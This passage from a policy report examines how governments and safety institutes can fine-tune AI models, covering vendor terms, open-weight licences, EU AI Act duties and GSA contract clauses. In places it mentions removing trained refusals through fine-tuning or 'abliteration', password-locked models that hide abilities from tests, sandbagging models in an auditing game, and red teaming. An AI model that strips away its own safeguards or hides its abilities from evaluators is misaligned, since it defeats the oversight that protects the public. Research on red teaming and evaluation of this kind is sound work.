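The rule against competing models matters more to ministries. With some exceptions, OpenAI forbids customers to use output "to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". Many teams now use a stronger model to write training examples because it is quicker and cheaper than hiring experts. A ministry that used OpenAI's models this way to build a national chatbot for the public could breach the rule. Whether a free public service "competes" with ChatGPT is debatable, so the ministry would want a written answer from OpenAI before it started.

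The late-2024 government terms allowed two exceptions. An agency could use output to train a model that sorts or classifies data, as long as it did not distribute the model. For example, it could build a tool to send incoming letters to the right department, but sharing that tool with municipalities might break the condition. Customers could also use output to tune models that OpenAI provided as part of its services, though this exception will be of little use once OpenAI stops accepting training jobs.

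#### Publishing results and keeping access

A safety institute or regulator usually wants to publish what it finds. The late-2024 government terms link to a separate OpenAI policy on sharing and publication, so an agency has to check that policy as well as the main contract. Special access can bring tighter limits on what an agency may disclose. For example, a public body that accepted the redaction terms of the Hugging Face investigation could not promise its minister or parliament a full account.

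OpenAI can also withdraw access. It may remove a customised GPT "at any time for any reason without notice", and it can end the licence for software on a customer's machines by written notice. Companies that suspect misuse can also suspend the account. Evaluators risk this because testing whether a model will help with an attack looks much like attempting one. If the host suspended the account halfway through, the institute would lose the tuned model and could not repeat its measurements.

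### What safety institutes get by agreement

Government safety institutes usually get access to models through voluntary agreements with developers rather than ordinary customer accounts. These agreements can give them a model before its release or a version without some of its safeguards. In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The announcement mentioned joint research on measuring and reducing risks but did not mention fine-tuning.

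The institutes' published work gives some idea of the access they have received. CAISI used less restricted versions of American models in its GLM-5.2 comparison, which gave it more freedom than a customer has, but it still only sent them tasks and studied what they did. The UK institute's auditing game with Anthropic and FAR.AI did involve training, but the sandbagging models came from an open-weight Llama model, so the game doesn't show that the institute could train Claude.

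A developer may have allowed more in private, but another public body could not cite any of these examples as a precedent for training a closed model. An agreement that covered training would also need to specify who supplies the data, whether the host's safety checks apply and who may see the results.

### The Mythos 5.1 case

The UK AI Security Institute lost a much more basic kind of access when Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026 without first letting the institute test it, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations did get access. The newspaper described the release as the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch.

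Anthropic gave no public explanation. British officials told the newspaper that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. The Cabinet Office was more diplomatic, telling ITPro (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*) that the institute continued to work with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra just the previous week, ahead of its release.

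The institute had shown that early access was useful. In April it tested a preview of the original Mythos, which became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Mythos 5.1 was also difficult to test after launch, because Anthropic offered it, with relaxed safeguards, only to approved partners in its Project Glasswing.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but it did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. The US government had more leverage. ITPro reports that Anthropic offered it expanded early access to get the June export controls on Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5 lifted, so American access may not have depended only on Anthropic's goodwill.

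Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called the report "just the start of what is to come" and argued that Britain could build its AI strategy on the institute for at most two more years. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, was more worried about safety than about Britain's position, because he considers the British institute more capable overall than CAISI. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory. TNW pointed out that a single withheld model may be an exception, especially as OpenAI had just submitted its own.

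Even if it was an exception, the institute apparently had no means of reversing it. Letting outsiders query a finished model takes little of a developer's staff time or computing, but letting them train it takes more and could produce a more dangerous version. A developer that declines a request for query access without giving a reason can decline one for training access just as easily.

### Why a safe harbour would not be enough

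*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes firmer protection for outside evaluators, arguing that rules against misuse also discourage honest research. Red teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses, and people who do it without permission risk a lawsuit or losing their accounts. Some companies run access programmes for researchers, but the paper finds these a poor substitute because they admit too narrow a group, provide too little funding and are not independent of the company.

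Longpre and colleagues ask developers for two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue people who test the company's models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Software companies already make similar promises to security researchers. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to suspend testers' accounts for that work.

A criminal could claim to be a researcher to gain protection. The proposal deals with this partly by removing protection from anyone who uses a flaw to cause harm. A company could also let independent organisations, such as universities, vet researchers in advance. This would spare the company from having to trust every stranger and prevent it from excluding critics by approving only researchers it liked.

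These commitments would make black-box testing much safer for a public body, which could try to get past a model's refusals and report what it found without risking its account. The legal promise might also cover some of the work that bans on reverse engineering now discourage.

A safe harbour protects people who use access they already have, so it would not give the institute a way to train the model. An institute with an ordinary account can only send prompts and receive answers. OpenAI could promise never to sue or suspend the institute and still refuse its training jobs. Even on a cloud that sells fine-tuning, the host could keep the account open while its safety checks blocked the tuned model.

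## Fine-tuning open-weight models, where no one need be asked

A public body that cannot train a hosted model can usually train an open-weight one, because the licence gives permission in advance. It has to read the licence first, since some licences have conditions that would rule out its project.

### How the licence gives consent

An open licence is a standing promise by the developer not to use its intellectual property rights against anyone who keeps to the terms. The European Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models (2025) list four rights that a licence must grant to count as free and open-source under the AI Act: to obtain the model, use it, modify it and redistribute it. The right to modify covers fine-tuning, and the right to redistribute lets a ministry pass its tuned weights on to schools or municipalities.

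Permissive licences grant all four rights with few conditions. Under the MIT licence, which DeepSeek chose for its R1 model, users only have to keep the copyright notice and the licence text with any copy they pass on. Apache 2.0, which covers OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, also requires anyone who redistributes a modified version to mark the files they changed. Its copyright permission is irrevocable, so a developer that came to dislike a ministry's project could release its next model under stricter terms but could not withdraw that permission for the current one.

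Other developers write their own "community" licences. Meta's licence for Llama 4 shows how much these can add.

| | Apache 2.0 | Llama 4 Community License |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | None listed | A use policy, which among other things forbids deliberately removing safety measures |
| Name of a tuned model that others receive | Free choice | Must begin with "Llama", and the distributor must display "Built with Llama" |
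| Regional limits | None | No rights to multimodal models for people domiciled in the EU or companies based there |
| Very large users | No limit | Companies that had over 700 million monthly users at the model's release must ask Meta |
| Withdrawal | Irrevocable copyright permission | Meta can end the licence after a breach, and the user must then delete the model |

For most ministries the naming rule is a small nuisance. Singapore's national AI programme complies by calling one of its models Llama-SEA-LION-v3-8B-IT. The regional limit is harder to interpret, since a European ministry is neither a person nor obviously a company, and it would want a written answer from Meta before starting. The use policy is a bigger problem for a safety institute, because it appears to forbid training Llama 4 to stop refusing dangerous requests. The institute can't switch to a permissively licensed model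 if it needs to test Llama 4.

Under the Commission's standard, a model is not open source if its terms limit use by very large users (as Llama's do), allow only research use, or ban redistribution. The Commission does accept narrow safety restrictions if they are proportionate and do not single out particular groups of users.

A ministry should check the licence of the original model as well as that of the tuned version, because the label on a download site may not match the terms that apply. *Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B* (2025), a listing by the hosting company Featherless for another Singaporean model, gives the licence as MIT. But that model builds on Gemma 3, and Google's terms for Gemma 3 require anyone who distributes a modified version to pass on Google's use restrictions.

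### Models for national languages

Taiwan and Singapore have both used open licences to make models that handle their own languages better. Both projects involved far more training than a typical fine-tuning job.

Taiwan's TAIDE team began with Meta's Llama 2. By May 2024 it had a 7-billion-parameter version for commercial use and a 13-billion-parameter version for academic research, according to *TAIDE has achieved success in one year* (2024), an announcement by Taiwan's national computing centre, NCHC. The team concentrated on five office tasks: writing articles, letters and summaries, and translating from Chinese to English and from English to Chinese.

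National Taiwan University's *TAIDE* reports that the team also added 24,720 Chinese characters and common words to the model's vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it uses to read text. A character missing from the list takes up several tokens, which makes the model slower and more expensive to run. The model has to learn to use each new entry, so this step needs a large amount of ordinary text as well as example answers. The team used only licensed texts, which avoids copyright problems.

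The evidence of TAIDE's quality is thin. Chuang and Chen's *Taiwan develops AI model matching GPT 3.5, geared towards enterprise use* cites the head of Taiwan's science council, describing his own agency's project, as saying that the 13-billion-weight model was nearing the level of GPT-3.5. PDIS's *Taiwan’s version of ChatGPT “TAIDE” downloaded over 170,000 times* shows that people wanted to try the model, but not how well it served them.

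Singapore's SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) comes from the government-funded programme AI Singapore. The programme trained its first models from scratch and then switched to building on Llama, Gemma and Qwen. *SEA-LION* (2025) describes the method for two versions that cover 11 languages, including Burmese, Khmer, Tamil and Thai:

1. Continued pre-training, in which the model goes on learning to predict the next token, now on large amounts of regional text.
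2. Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning.
3. Alignment, which trains it towards the kinds of answers people prefer.
4. Merging, which combines the weights of several versions into one model.

AI Singapore trained a later version, built on Qwen3 32B, on about 100 billion tokens of text in seven languages and then on about 8 million question-and-answer pairs, according to Featherless' *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT*.

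AI Singapore measures its models on SEA-HELM, a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages. Its model built on Gemma 3 ranked fourth of 55 overall and first for Tamil and Filipino, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*, and can run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. AI Singapore helped design the tests and Google supplied the original model, so both had an interest in a good result. Even so, a ministry in Manila can learn more from a ranking on local-language tests than from a score on an English exam. The result also shows that a fairly small model can beat much larger ones at a job its makers trained it for.

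### R1 1776 and the politics of a model

The American search company Perplexity went further in February 2025 and trained DeepSeek's R1 to give answers that DeepSeek had trained it not to give. R1 avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors, or repeated the official line on them. According to eWeek, Perplexity's team wrote that it could not use R1's reasoning abilities "without first mitigating its bias and censorship". Perplexity called its version R1 1776.

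Running R1 on American servers would not have removed its censorship. CAISI's 2025 tests found the censorship in downloaded copies of DeepSeek models too, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. It therefore seemed to come from the weights rather than a filter on DeepSeek's own service.

Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and collected about 40,000 user prompts on them in several languages, according to There's AI For That's *R1 1776*. It then trained the model on answers that included their reasoning, and released the result under the MIT licence. To test the tuned model, Perplexity wrote more than 1,000 questions in several languages, and human reviewers and other language models judged how often it dodged a question or gave a sanitised reply. Perplexity's model documentation, *R1 1776*, calls the model "unbiased,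 accurate, and factual" and says the company also checked the model's mathematics and reasoning.

The test supports only part of that description. A model can stop dodging questions and still answer them wrongly, and Casademunt and colleagues found that falsehoods remained in censored models' answers even after the most successful training in their study. A public body that repeats the exercise should count true and false statements, as they did. Perplexity chose the topics, trained the model and marked the results itself, so the public body should also have someone outside the project write the questions.

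An outside check matters even more when a government does the training, because the same method would work just as well to teach a model the government's own political line, and the MIT licence would allow it.

### Tests of Chinese models without tuning

The American and British governments have tested several open-weight Chinese models, but nothing in their published accounts suggests that they fine-tuned any of them.

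In April, CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested a gap of about two months. In July, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without removing its trained refusals, which it could have done by fine-tuning or by "abliteration", which edits the weights to suppress the internal activity that goes with refusing. CAISI calls its results on the model's safeguards a lower bound, because they show only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompting.

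Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall for hacking in a joint British and American test, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The results were published before the model's weights were due to be released.

That gap narrowed quickly. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported on a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download. The model broke all the way through a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, while Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 did so in two of ten. Each successful attack cost about $42. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, quotes the institute: "we did not need to jailbreak or modify it", since the model had not refused any of the hacking tasks.

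A tuned test copy would have been more useful for biology. GLM-5.2 declined some of CAISI's sensitive biology questions, and in OpenAI's worst-case study, tuning raised biology scores far more than hacking scores. The agencies had the weights but may have had good reasons for only prompting the models, such as time, cost or the danger of creating such a copy. Ministers should know, though, that these results describe the models as released.

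### When the tuner becomes a provider

Under the EU's AI Act, the company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the market is its "provider" and has duties such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. Someone who modifies the model can become the provider of the new version. The definition of a provider includes public authorities, so a ministry cannot assume it is exempt.

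The Act doesn't specify how much modification is enough. According to the European Commission, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission expects such an effect if the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

For many language models, the guidelines estimate training computation as

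$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D$$

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *P* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is there because training takes about six operations per weight for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. Some large models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, and for these a common adjustment is to count only the active weights.

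Suppose a ministry tunes a model with 100 billion active weights on 100,000 question-and-answer pairs of 500 tokens each, or 50 million tokens in all:

$$C \approx 6 \times 10^{11} \times 5 \times 10^{7} = 3 \times 10^{19}$$

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is among the most capable. If the original took 10²⁵, a third of that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, roughly 110,000 times the size of the ministry's job. Even if the model had ten times as many weights in total and the Commission counted all of them, the job would still be about 11,000 times too small.

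Projects like SEA-LION come closer. When a modifier trains all the weights of the original model, *P* cancels out of both calculations, so the one-third rule can be applied by comparing token counts. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, and Google trained the 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 on about 14 trillion. Featherless reports that the Singaporean version of Gemma was trained on 500 billion tokens.

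| Training run | Operations | One third of the original's computation | How far below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry's 50 million tokens | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 110,000 times |
| SEA-LION on Qwen3 32B, 100 billion tokens | 1.9 × 10²² | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 120 times |
| SEA-LION on Gemma 3 27B, 500 billion tokens | 8.1 × 10²² | 7.6 × 10²³ | 9 times |

The result can change if the developer keeps its training figures secret. A modifier that doesn't know how much computation went into the original model, and cannot estimate it, has to use a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², for all others. The Gemma project's 8.1 × 10²² operations would be well over the lower threshold. A European ministry planning a national language model therefore has a practical reason to choose an original model whose developer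 publishes its training figures.

#### How firm the rule is

The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that computation is not the only criterion, and Technology's Legal Edge, a blog by another law firm, DLA Piper, notes that the Commission will judge a "significant change" case by case. Their caution is reasonable, because a few hours of training can remove a model's refusals, and that may change its risks much more than training on 100 billion tokens of Burmese and Thai would. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* is more reassuring than the guidelines. It says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and then mentions only the one-third threshold. Neither the FAQ nor the guidelines are legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

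The 2026 amendments to the Act seem to have left the rule unchanged. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of that summer's amendments, lists none that affect modifiers. Since August 2, 2026, however, the Commission has been able to fine providers that break the rules.

A ministry that did cross the threshold would have to document its own changes but not the original model, summarise the data it added and adopt a copyright policy for that data. If the original model counted as having systemic risk, the tuned version would too, and the ministry would also have to notify the Commission, assess the model's risks and keep it secure.

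These duties depend on the model being "placed on the market", which can happen without a sale. The guidelines count internal use if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. A model that helps officials decide benefit claims could count. A test copy that never leaves a laboratory probably doesn't. However, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies against assuming that models they keep in-house are outside the Act.

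Separate duties apply to the finished service, however little training went into the model. A ministry that builds a tuned model into a system for a high-risk purpose, such as law enforcement or education, may become that system's provider. Mayer Brown gives December 2, 2027 as the new start date for the rules on high-risk systems but says it is unclear whether the delay covers public authorities.

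### What an open licence leaves out of reach

The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. In its December tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the hardest simulated network, but Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 could not. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

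The delay before open-weight models catch up with closed ones may be useful to a safety institute, because tests of today's closed models give some warning of what anyone will soon be able to download and train. But the institute still cannot study a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra by fine-tuning an open-weight model such as Kimi.

The tuner also has to keep up with new models by itself. Each one lacks the changes the tuner made to the last, so the tuner has to start again. TAIDE's first update on Llama 3.1 came after a gap of ten months, according to PDIS.

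Even when a developer permits a use, a public body's own government may forbid it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models. The joint report's foreword compares these models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that the United States later spent years and billions of dollars removing from its networks. An American agency that built a service on Qwen or Kimi might one day have to replace the model, even though the licence allowed everything the agency did.

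Like any tuned copy, R1 1776 did not change the developer's own service, so anyone who opened DeepSeek's app was still using the model DeepSeek had trained.

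## Buying the right to fine-tune through a government contract

A government can also try to negotiate better terms than a developer offers ordinary customers. Vendors have a reason to consider its requests because it buys for many agencies at once. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies buy from, spent much of 2026 writing a standard clause for AI purchases, numbered 552.239-7001. The clause covers ownership of tuned models at length but does much less to help agencies get them.

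### One clause in three versions

GSA published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March, and it covered every contract for AI capabilities. A narrower revision in June applied only where a large language model processes government data. The final text took effect on October 19. It is a "class deviation", which means GSA has departed from its own regulation before formally changing it. According to an April memo (GSA, 2026), GSA's staff must follow a deviation in place of the published regulation. Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

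Under the clause, a tuned model is a "Custom Development". In the March draft, the term meant any change that a vendor made to an AI system specifically for the government under the contract, including the results of training or fine-tuning. It also covered simpler work, such as configurations and workflows.

| | March draft | June revision | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns tuned versions | The government | The government | Probably as in June; fine-tuned weights are explicitly Custom Developments |
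| Who owns the base model | The contractor or its supplier | The contractor | Probably as in June |
| The government's licence | Any lawful government purpose, for the length of the contract | Only the purposes and scope of the contract, using commercially available features | Probably as in June |
| Testing and suspension | The government may run its own automated tests on the deployed system, and suspend use until the vendor fixes any problems | The government may suspend use until the vendor fixes any problems | The government may run its own automated tests on the deployed system, and suspend use at any time |
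| Conflict with the vendor's terms | The clause prevails | The clause prevails | The clause prevails, even over terms that users accept by clicking |

The June column draws on two law firms' summaries, Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) and Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, found that both drafts gave the government ownership of Custom Developments. "Probably" in the last column marks an inference, because Will describes the main changes in the final text and mentions none to ownership or the licence. An agency should check the official wording before relying on either term.

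### Owning a tuned model without a right to make one

The March draft barred a vendor's AI system from refusing an agency's requests on the basis of the vendor's own discretionary policies, but GSA added that the rule did not require "retraining of the model or alteration of model weights". A vendor could therefore have complied by changing its usage policy or switching off the filters around the model, leaving in place any refusals that the model had learned in training. The agency would own any version that the vendor chose to make for it without those refusals, but it could not require the vendor to make one.

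The licence didn't fill this gap, even in its broadest form. The March draft let the government operate the system "through agreed-upon methods", submit data and receive answers, give its staff access, and connect the system to its own software. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes a similar list in the June revision. Neither list included a right to modify the model, which every genuinely open licence grants. The March draft did require vendors to set up a channel for the government to request modifications, but not to carry out those requests.

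The final text doesn't appear to include a right to train the model. Both Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, and Will describe rights to test the model, suspend it, receive warning of harmful changes and try out a replacement, but neither describes a right to train it.

#### The vendor's terms still matter

An agency still needs a contractual right to fine-tune, even though the clause overrides a vendor's standard terms. The final version prevails even over click-through agreements, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). That would help an agency if, for instance, a vendor's terms let the vendor train on government data. But the clause overrides only terms that conflict with it, and it doesn't mention a right to fine-tune. A vendor that declines to sell fine-tuning therefore doesn't breach it, so OpenAI could go on turning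 away new fine-tuning customers.

The June licence made this even harder by covering only commercially available features. If a vendor withdraws fine-tuning from all customers, it can argue that the government's licence no longer covers fine-tuning.

#### The ban on training with government data

Another obstacle is a rule that protects agencies. The March draft listed training and fine-tuning among the prohibited uses of government data, and Letson and colleagues report that contractors may not fine-tune on it. The rule is meant to keep vendors from improving their commercial products with an agency's case files, which is sensible, but an agency that wants a model tuned on those files has to make an exception.

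The March draft allowed a vendor to use government data to perform "the specific requirements of this contract", and allowed the contracting officer to authorise other uses in writing. The agency and the vendor could also agree to change the clause's terms on data and intellectual property for a particular order. An agency could therefore buy a right to fine-tune by writing it into the order, but only if the vendor agreed. An order that only bought access to a model would leave the ban in place.

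#### What ownership is worth

If the vendor agrees and tunes a model with an adapter, the agency owns the adapter but can use it only with the base model, which still belongs to the vendor. The agency's licence to use that model ends with the contract, and the June revision did not require the vendor to disclose its model weights. Unless the base model is open-weight, the agency could be unable to run its adapter after the contract ends.

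An agency could also lose its fine-tuned model when the contract ends. Zava reports that the final clause requires vendors to permanently delete Custom Developments, including "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches" and all backups, and to document the deletion. This protects any government secrets that the model learned, but an agency that wants to keep its tuned version has to tell the vendor in writing before the contract ends.

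#### Testing, and the threat to stop using the model

The testing right covers the system as the vendor has deployed and configured it for government users, so it doesn't entitle an agency to a test copy, which would deliberately differ from the deployed system. Automated benchmarks can miss hidden abilities, as the experiments with password-locked models showed. The final clause also requires only that the vendor use its "best efforts" to provide the tools for testing.

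The right to suspend use may be more valuable, because an agency that spends a lot with a vendor could threaten to suspend use unless the vendor retrains the model. Under the June draft, a suspension would last until the vendor had dealt with the performance problems, but the final text allows one at any time.

The final clause requires vendors to make reasonable efforts to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said this leaves some room for an official "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor", though he thought the final version less open to political misuse than the drafts. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase she found unclear. If officials can use a purchase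 contract to push a vendor into retraining a model, they can do it for bad reasons as well as good ones. The threat of losing the sale is also weak when the vendor can afford to lose it, and it achieves little against a reseller that cannot change the model.

### What vendors objected to

GSA compromised first on the licence. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* connects the "any lawful" wording of the March draft to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the Pentagon demanded similar terms. After vendors protested, GSA extended the deadline for comments to April 3 and postponed the clause, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The June revision limited the licence to the work in each contract and protected vendors' trade secrets and "Background Data" (content and other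 intellectual property that a vendor already owned). The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence (PSC, 2026) but wanted GSA to narrow its ownership claims too.

Ownership of tuned models remained in dispute over the summer. At GSA's listening session in July, critics called the definition of Custom Developments too broad, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. BSA, a software industry group, asked GSA to revise the terms on ownership and licensing. The final text expanded the definition of Background Data to include property that a vendor develops independently of the contract, which should make it easier to separate the vendor's work from the government's. But fine-tuned weights still count as Custom Developments.

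#### Contractors that do not own the model

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) raised the more basic difficulty that most contractors use or integrate someone else's model. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The March draft made this company responsible for its AI supplier's compliance, although the company had clicked to accept the supplier's terms and could not negotiate them.

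GSA eased this burden. The final clause applies to subcontractors only if they handle government data, and the main contractor must use its best efforts to vet them. The clause also eases the contractor's duties when a supplier retires a model, giving it five business days to pass on the supplier's notice and requiring it to use best efforts to provide the replacement once it is available.

An agency cannot buy the right to fine-tune a model from a reseller that does not hold that right, whatever the reseller signs. The agency needs written consent from the company that controls the weights, usually the developer.

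#### Open models

An agency could avoid this difficulty by hiring a contractor to tune an open-weight model, but the clause complicates that too. The March draft would have banned all foreign AI systems, including Qwen and Kimi. The June revision instead told contractors to "maximize" their use of models from American companies. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected, partly because they feared the clause might still exclude open-source AI.

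The final text relaxes the rules on foreign control for models whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and training data. Most models that a contractor would want to tune are open-weight models, which don't get this exception because their developers publish the weights but not the training code and data. A developer that only published its weights might not count as a subcontractor, since it never handles the government's data. Still, a contractor that plans to tune a Chinese model should get the contracting officer's approval before spending money on training.

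The US government is an unusually large customer, yet GSA withdrew its broad licence within about three months. A smaller country is unlikely to get sweeping rights over a leading model through a standard clause. It may do better to ask for a specific training job on a specific model, because the vendor would give up less by agreeing.

### Who does the training when a vendor serves a state

Some developers have already made or installed models for a government. Three American cases show different ways of dividing the work.

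Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, a set of models for US national security agencies that work with classified material. According to Anthropic, the models refuse less often when given classified information, and are better at understanding intelligence documents and languages that matter to national security. Anthropic did the training, and the agencies shaped the models by giving feedback on what they needed.

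In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a government supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for use by scientists there and at two other national laboratories. OpenAI's announcement was about using the model for research, not training it further. Having the weights on its own machine removes one practical barrier for a laboratory that wants to fine-tune, but it would still need the contract to permit the training, and probably OpenAI's software and advice.

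In the third case, reported by *MIT Technology Review* in March 2026, the Pentagon was still discussing plans for secure facilities where AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, though company staff with security clearances might occasionally see some of it. The main danger is that a model can repeat what it learned in training. If units with different clearances shared one tuned model, it could reveal classified information to someone not authorized to see it.

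In all three cases the developer trains the model, or trained it before handing it over. The cases are therefore good precedents for a ministry that wants a vendor to make it a special version, but weaker ones for a safety institute, which may not want the developer to choose the training data and run a test of its own product.

Most agencies buy only the use of an existing model. In October, GSA announced a 40% discount on federal agencies' token-based use of Claude, with no minimum purchase, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). An agency that wants to change the model has to negotiate for that separately.

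### What a fine-tuning clause has to settle

Suppose a tax authority wants a vendor to fine-tune a hosted model on 5,000 past letters so that the model can draft replies to taxpayers. The terms below would suit that contract, and would also suit a safety institute if changed where its needs differ.

1. Model versions. The vendor will tune the exact version that the order names, and will offer the same training on its replacement before retiring the old one. GSA's final clause asks for reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days with a major new version and 15 with a minor one. That may be long enough to test a replacement, but the authority also has to repeat the training and check the result. It should ask for at least 90 days. Commercial notice can be shorter: Anthropic gave developers 61 days' warning before the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30.

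2. Methods. The authority may use supervised fine-tuning, choose the examples and settings, and run the job as often as it needs to. The contract should name each method, because a phrase such as "model customisation" could mean no more than a new set of instructions. A safety institute should add reinforcement learning and training against refusals. It should also ask the vendor to waive any minimum number of examples.

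3. Data secrecy. The vendor may use the letters for this job and for nothing else. This wording gives the written permission that a general ban on training with government data would otherwise withhold. The same protection should cover the tuned weights and the records of the training, which could reveal how officials decide cases. GSA's final clause offers a useful definition here: "government usage context" includes records that show how the government works, even if they do so only when someone reads them together.

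4. Refusal rights. The vendor may reject a training job only for reasons that the contract lists, and must explain its decision in writing within ten working days. An independent expert will settle disputes. For the tax authority, the list could be short, such as illegal content or a security risk to other customers. A safety institute also needs an exemption from the vendor's ordinary safety checks. The vendor can reasonably ask in return that nobody use the test copy for anything else.

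5. Custody. The vendor will keep the tuned version separate from other customers' models, and will log each time its staff open it. If the vendor won't hand over the base model, the authority should at least receive its adapter, the training data and a record of the settings, so that it can repeat the work elsewhere. When the vendor is a reseller, the developer must sign this part of the contract too.

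6. Duration. The authority may use the tuned version, together with the base model that it needs, throughout the contract and for twelve months afterwards. The extra year gives it time to move the service to another model.

7. Deletion. The vendor will delete the letters once the authority accepts the tuned model. It will delete the tuned weights only after the authority confirms in writing that it no longer needs them. Zava recommends agreeing on the format of the deletion record before signing, so that the record accounts for weights and caches as well as uploaded files. A safety institute may want its test copy deleted much sooner, on the day that it finishes the evaluation.

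8. Price. The vendor will fix the price of using the tuned model as well as the price of training it. At OpenAI's rates for GPT-4.1, one training pass would cost about 62.50 dollars, as in the earlier example. Suppose the authority then drafted two million replies a year, with 1,500 tokens of input and 300 of output for each. The tuned model would cost 16,200 dollars a year and the ordinary one 10,800, so the higher rate for use would cost 5,400 dollars a year, more than 80 times the price of the training run. Staff time for preparing examples and testing the model would probably cost more than either. If the vendor retires the model early, it should repeat the training on the replacement at no charge.

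## Compelling access in the European Union and the United Kingdom

If a developer will not license or sell the right to train its model, a public body needs a law that overrides the refusal. The EU's AI Act comes closest. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose AI model, including its weights, and to fine a provider that refuses. But only the Commission can use this power, and the article that grants it doesn't mention fine-tuning. The United Kingdom seems to have no such law for AI models, although two of its regulators can order companies to carry out tests.

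### How the Commission can demand access

The power to compel access comes from Article 92 of the AI Act. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, runs the evaluations. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 92*, allows an evaluation for either of two purposes:

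- To check whether a provider is meeting its obligations, if the information the Commission gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
- To investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. An alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, is the typical reason but not a required one.

A national ministry or safety institute cannot use Article 92 itself. It would have to persuade the AI Office to open an evaluation.

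#### The access decision

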